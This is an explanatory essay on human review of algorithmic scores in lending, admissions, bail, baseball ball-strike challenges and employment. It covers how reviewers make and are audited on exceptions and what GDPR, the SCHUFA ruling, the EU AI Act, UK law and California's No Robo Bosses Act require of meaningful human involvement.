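Many institutions ask reviewers to write down a reason for each override. A reason helps only if somebody can check it. "Starts a better-paid job on 1 June, confirmed by employer" can be checked, but Kentucky's judges could write just "flight risk". Requiring a reason also makes overriding more work than agreeing, so a busy reviewer may agree to save time. A bank could reduce this bias by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the algorithm.

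Reviewers also need some protection from blame when an exception ends in default. A reviewer who makes 100 exceptions for good prospects will see about ten defaults, and the bank will still earn 50 units. If his manager treats each default as a mistake, he will learn to refuse everyone. The bank could promise to judge each exception by what he knew and checked at the time, and hold him accountable for his overall results. But if the bank protected him completely, he would have little reason to phone the employer.

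### What reviewers see

Lee and colleagues used their two admissions models to test whether a score sways experienced reviewers. In the 2022 admissions cycle, officers at the university read 19,545 applications. Each came with a 1-to-10 score from one of the two models, chosen at random. The officers saw only that score, with no indication of how uncertain it was.

The models gave different scores to 14,305 of the applicants. Among these, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Bigger differences between the two scores didn't have consistently bigger effects.

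Lee and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. Only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, and the margin of error allows for an effect of up to about one percentage point, so seeing the higher score could have improved an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or used them but ignored small differences. The university had presented the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cutoff and no recommended decision. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions a good deal when the law attached a recommendation to a risk level they already knew. An institution that wants its reviewers to judge independently is therefore probably safer showing them a score without a recommendation, although courts and admissions offices differ in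 many other ways.

Showing reviewers less detail can sometimes improve their decisions. Suppose a loan officer who distrusts software sees its estimate that an applicant has a 55 percent chance of repaying, and refuses her although approval is the better choice. If the software showed only that her chance was above 50 percent, he would be more likely to approve, because the estimate could be 55 or 95 percent.

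Dreyfuss and Hoong tested different ways of showing an AI score to loan specialists. The 150 specialists judged simplified versions of real applications and earned ten cents for each correct decision. Some saw no score, some saw the exact score, and others saw only whether it was above or below a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70 percent. Fifty percent was the right cutoff because a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost the same in this experiment. Specialists who saw only whether the score was above or below 50 percent were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those who saw none. They also decided about 7 percent faster than those who saw the exact score.

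The result doesn't fully apply to exceptions. The specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, so the best they could do was follow it. A reviewer who has information the AI lacks also needs to know how far an applicant is from the cutoff, because news of a better job may justify a loan to someone just below it but not to someone far below. If the screen showed only "below the cutoff" for both, the reviewer couldn't tell them apart. A label such as "just below" would make the difference clear and keep most of the simplicity.

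A bank could also ask the reviewer for his own estimate before showing him the model's. He would then have to form a view of the case, and the bank could later check whether his estimates added anything to the model's. A large gap would prompt him to look for the reason. The gap makes sense if he knows the applicant has a new job that isn't in the model's data. If both estimates rely on the same payslip, he has no new evidence and should probably accept the model's.

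Asking reviewers for an estimate first takes more time, and a reviewer who has committed to a figure may defend it out of pride. Doing this in only a random fraction of cases would give the bank most of the evidence while reducing both problems.

### Letting people adjust the score

Reviewers may accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model's forecasts when they could change them, even if only slightly.

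That suggests a compromise in which the reviewer can move a score by a few points. With a limit of five points, he could lift our applicant from 197 to 202 but couldn't approve someone who scored 180. The limit caps the damage a bad reviewer can do, and it works much like a review band. The bank should keep the original score so it can tell these exceptions from ordinary approvals.

The option to adjust doesn't always have this effect. In the earlier experiment on performance reviews, it did not make managers more willing to use a low final rating.

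Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The interventions reduced aversion slightly, with an average effect of 0.23. If attitudes follow a bell curve and the effect is in standard deviations, it would move an average person to about the 59th percentile. Changes to the setting where people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task as more objective.

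These figures measure acceptance rather than accuracy. Telling a reviewer that his colleagues like the software would make him more willing to follow it whether it was good or bad, and he might approve wrongful refusals of seasonal workers. Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that adding a human to an automated process led people to use it more but made the decisions less accurate. According to Lee and colleagues, the human monitors in that study were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were worst.

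### Appeals in baseball

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, an umpire calls it a strike if it was inside the strike zone and a ball if it was outside. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players appeal these calls to a machine. A human decides first and a machine can correct the decision, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

MLB (2025) announced a challenge system in which twelve cameras track every pitch. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call by immediately tapping his hat or helmet, without help from anyone else, and the answer takes about 15 seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the umpire's call. A team with none left at the start of an extra inning gets one for that inning. ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* (2026) adds that these extra challenges don't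 accumulate.

The cameras could have called every pitch, but the league says players strongly preferred challenges. Fans at trial games in spring 2025 preferred the challenge system to human umpires alone, by 69 percent to 31 percent.

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and won 54 percent of them, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers, who have the best view, won 59 percent, batters 49 percent and pitchers 40 percent.

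The 54 percent success rate covers only the calls that players challenged, so it doesn't mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. Players challenged only 2.6 percent of ball and strike calls in the first three weeks of the season, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*, so the machine overturned about 1.4 percent of all calls. Wrong calls that nobody challenged still stood.

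The challenges also offer a rough test of the budget model, which predicts that people become less choosy as time runs out and when they have more overrides left. Over the season, players won 61 percent of their challenges in the first three innings but only 40 percent in the ninth, normally the last. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) groups challenges up to June by how many the team had left.

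| Inning | Success with two challenges left | Success with one left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 56.6% | 57.9% |
| 8 | 43.6% | 52.4% |
| 9 | 36.3% | 45.7% |

In the last two innings, players with a challenge to spare used it on more doubtful calls, as the model predicts. Earlier in the game, the number of challenges they had left made almost no difference.

A low success rate can be consistent with good judgement, because some calls matter more than others. Walt Weiss, who manages Atlanta, told his players that "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have". When a call could decide the game, even a 40 percent chance of overturning it may be worth a challenge.

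The rule that a team keeps its challenge when it wins would suit other kinds of appeal, because it discourages weak appeals without using up the allowance of someone who is right. The threat of an appeal may also make the person making the first decision more careful. Dodgers manager Dave Roberts thinks umpires now concentrate harder because nobody wants to be embarrassed, though this is only his impression.

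Lending differs from baseball in ways that make appeals harder. The strike zone has an exact definition, so the machine can settle an appeal in seconds, but nobody can check whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Players also get plenty of practice, although some hardly use the system even so. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to bat 686 times without challenging a call. A loan applicant may appeal only once in her life, and she knows her own circumstances but not the formula, so the bank would have to tell her which facts counted against her. Charging a fee for failed appeals would deter poor applicants with good cases as well as people with weak ones.

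### Auditing the exceptions

An institution can't judge its reviewers by appeals alone, because appeals cover only contested decisions. It also needs to check uncontested decisions, and the most useful step is to assign cases to reviewers at random. Otherwise, a reviewer who gets easier cases will look more skilful than he is.

Suppose a bank randomly gives two reviewers 500 cases each from just below the cutoff.

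| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions made | 100 | 25 |
| Defaults | 15 | 3 |
| Default rate | 15% | 12% |
| Profit (1 unit per repaid loan, −4 per default) | +25 | +10 |

Ben has the lower default rate, but Ana earns the bank more. A manager who looked only at defaults would tell Ana to be stricter, when Ben should probably be making more exceptions. The bank assigned the cases at random, so it can compare their total profits fairly, but it would want more cases before acting on the difference. It should also compare how often applicants from different groups get exceptions.

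A bank can easily check its lenient exceptions, because it sees whether the borrower repays. When reviewers reject applicants who passed the cutoff, the bank can follow FICO's advice and approve a small share of them anyway to see whether they repay. A court can't release dangerous defendants as an experiment, but it can compare strict and lenient judges who see similar cases.

The written reasons show which exceptions keep coming up. If reviewers cited a job offer that the employer had confirmed in 40 of last year's 200 exceptions, the bank should consider adding a question about job offers to the application form and giving points for the answer. Every applicant with a confirmed offer would then get the same points, and reviewers could spend their time on rarer circumstances.

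The bank should test the new question before relying on it. Reviewers made exceptions only for the job offers that convinced them, so those borrowers probably repaid more often than applicants with job offers would in general. Some applicants may also invent offers once they learn that offers earn points. The bank could ask the question for a year without counting the answer, check a sample of the offers with employers, and track how often borrowers who reported an offer repay.

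## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Some institutions have to offer human review whether or not it is worthwhile. Laws in the EU, the UK and California require a person to take part in certain decisions or to reconsider them on request, and a much older rule stops public authorities from applying their policies too rigidly. These laws mostly concern whether the reviewer played a real part, and they largely let the institution decide which cases deserve an exception.

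### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

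There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also provide suitable safeguards.

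The UK kept Article 22, which covers "solely" automated decisions, when it left the EU. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a decision isn't solely automated if someone weighs up and interprets the result before applying it to the person. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* adds that a rubber stamp doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. Under that guidance, a bank couldn't avoid the article by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal.

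An organisation can therefore meaningfully involve a person in every decision, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply, or automate decisions under one of the exceptions and provide a reviewer for people who ask. A bank with a review band does both. The woman who scored 197 gets a reviewer without asking, but if he considers her case properly and still refuses her, Article 22 doesn't entitle her to a second review. An applicant who scored 150 gets a reviewer only if they ask.

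Article 22 doesn't specify what counts as a good reason for the reviewer to depart from the score. A bank can refuse an applicant again and still comply, as long as it listens to her and considers what she says.

### When the score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores consumers and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

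The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that last argument in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21). It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused consumers a loan when their score was low.

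The judges worried that applicants would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. An applicant couldn't demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had worked out the score. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law provided one, which that court seriously doubted.

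A credit agency can acquire legal duties if a bank buys its scores and the bank's reviewers almost never depart from the cutoff. If the reviewers approve five of 1,000 applicants with low scores, their practice looks like the one in the SCHUFA case, and the agency's score probably counts as the decision. If they approve 300, a low score leads to refusal in 70% of cases, not almost all. The judges gave no figure, so it is hard to say what would follow if the reviewers approved 50. Whether an agency is making decisions therefore depends partly on how its customers behave, which the agency may not know.

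The ruling leaves the power to make exceptions split between the agency and the bank. Someone at the agency can correct an applicant's record if it is wrong but can't approve a loan. An applicant who is about to start a better job therefore needs the bank's reviewer, who can approve the loan but may not know how the agency produced the score.

The judges did not decide how the law applies when a bank uses its own scorecard. The gap in protection is smaller in that case, because the bank knows the formula and can explain it. But its reviewers still have to do more than confirm refusals, or the bank's own decisions will count as solely automated.

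### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment and assessing whether people are creditworthy. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. She must also be able to stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

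These duties make exceptions possible but don't require any. A bank could install software with a prominent override button that nobody ever presses. Ben Green thinks this kind of oversight makes a poor system look acceptable. It is also hard to prove that a reviewer is aware of automation bias, because a training record shows only that someone warned the reviewer about it.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 says two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing and border control.

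The duties for lending and employment were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. According to the National Law Review, Annex III covers employment and credit assessment, and Annex I covers medical devices and machinery.

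### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law, and the last of the changes took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as in credit scoring.

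The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about which cases count. The Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a reviewer who could step in but never does would meet the standard. The different wording suggests that the opportunity to step in isn't enough for a bank or an employer.

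The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), describes the reform as a shift from prohibition to safeguards. An organisation with a lawful reason to use someone's data can now usually automate a significant decision about them, provided it tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A bank whose reviewers do very little may therefore still be able to use its system, but it has to offer these safeguards.

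The ICO's older guidance, written for Article 22, describes real review in more detail. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and be confident that nobody will penalise them for it. They should consider all the data the system used, and other factors too. If they can use only the system's own data, the ICO thinks their review may not be meaningful enough. It suggests that reviewers might talk to the person concerned. In March 2026 the ICO published new draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code of practice.

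Many employers seem to fall short of this standard. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and Keystone Law (2026) quotes its finding that many who automate recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many of them had described their tools as decision support. The impact assessment cites a survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI reported checking its outputs. This doesn't contradict the ICO's finding, because the survey covered many uses besides recruitment, but an organisation's own description of its checks is weak evidence that they are real.

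### Firing and discipline in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

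California's rule helps employees when the evidence is unclear, because an employer that primarily relies on an automated system's output can't act on it until a person has corroborated it. The employee doesn't have to ask for this check. Under Article 22, an automated refusal normally stands unless the applicant asks for a review and the reviewer changes it.

But corroboration may add little if the reviewer uses only the system's own data. Suppose attendance software recommends firing a warehouse worker for five absences, but its records don't show that she was on approved medical leave. A reviewer who checks those records will find five absences and confirm the decision. He would discover the mistake only by looking at her personnel file or asking her. The California Legislature's committee analysis, *SB 947*, says an earlier version of the bill would have required an "independent investigation".

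The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer could try to avoid the duty by arguing that the software was only one factor. The law doesn't cover hiring, unlike a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025. But the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* says that an employer who primarily relied on software must tell the employee so in writing. She can then ask for a description of the data about her, which might help her spot the missing medical leave.

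### Public authorities and rigid policies

In England and other common-law countries, a public authority with the power to decide individual cases may not follow a policy so rigidly that it stops considering each case. Lawyers call such rigidity fettering discretion. The leading English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, was about a cutoff. The government could give firms grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each.

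In 1970 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled for the government. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided it always listened to "anyone with something new to say". The government had to hear British Oxygen's case but did not have to make an exception for it.

Writing an exception into a policy isn't always enough to make it lawful. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled against a health authority in north-west Lancashire that refused to fund gender reassignment surgery unless there was an overriding clinical need. The judges found that the policy was effectively a blanket ban, because the authority didn't really believe in the treatment and so was unlikely to find that anyone needed it.

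This rule is the closest of them to Cen and Raghavan's proposed right to be an exception, because the authority has to be open to the possibility that its policy doesn't suit a particular person. A benefits office with discretion over payments would probably break the rule if it told staff never to depart from a score, even if the score was usually right. But the rule doesn't help a private bank's customers. It also doesn't help if Parliament has fixed the cutoff in law, because the authority then has no discretion to fetter.

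LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report on UK public bodies, notes that many automated decisions outside Article 22 are still subject to human review under other rules.

### Showing that a review was real

An institution may have to convince a regulator or a court that its reviewers do more than agree with the software. Time per case can show that a review wasn't real, because nobody can read a file and phone an employer in 40 seconds. But a file kept open for 20 minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer was working on it. Neither the GDPR nor the UK Act sets a minimum time.

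Authority is easier to check. An investigator can ask whether the reviewer can change the result, whether he needs a supervisor's signature to override it but not to accept it, and what happened to colleagues whose exceptions went badly. If a bank forbids loans to anyone who scores below 200, its reviewer can't approve the woman who scored 197, so his involvement isn't meaningful however long he spends on her file. A bank that wants its decisions to count as human ones therefore has to let its reviewers make some exceptions.

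The ICO also considers it important to record how often and why reviewers reject the system's output. But a low override rate alone proves nothing, because it depends on both the software's quality and the reviewer's care. In these made-up examples, each reviewer sees 1,000 cases and overrides 1 percent of them.

| | Errors he could have found | Overrides | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
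| Good model, overrides picked at random | 10 | 10 | Probably none |
| Poor model, careless reviewer | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Under the ICO's guidance, reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated if they routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. A careful reviewer with a good model could defend a low override rate by showing what he checked when he agreed with it. If an institution set a minimum override rate instead, reviewers could meet it by overriding cases at random.

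A bank could test a reviewer more directly by planting errors. It could take 20 closed files, change each recommendation to one it knows is wrong, and mix the files into his queue. No applicant's loan would depend on the result. If he normally overrides 1 percent of recommendations but catches 18 of the 20 planted errors, his low override rate probably reflects a good model. If he catches only two, he is probably approving most recommendations without checking them. The test covers only errors he can find in the file, so the bank would still need his notes to see whether he ever phones an applicant's employer.
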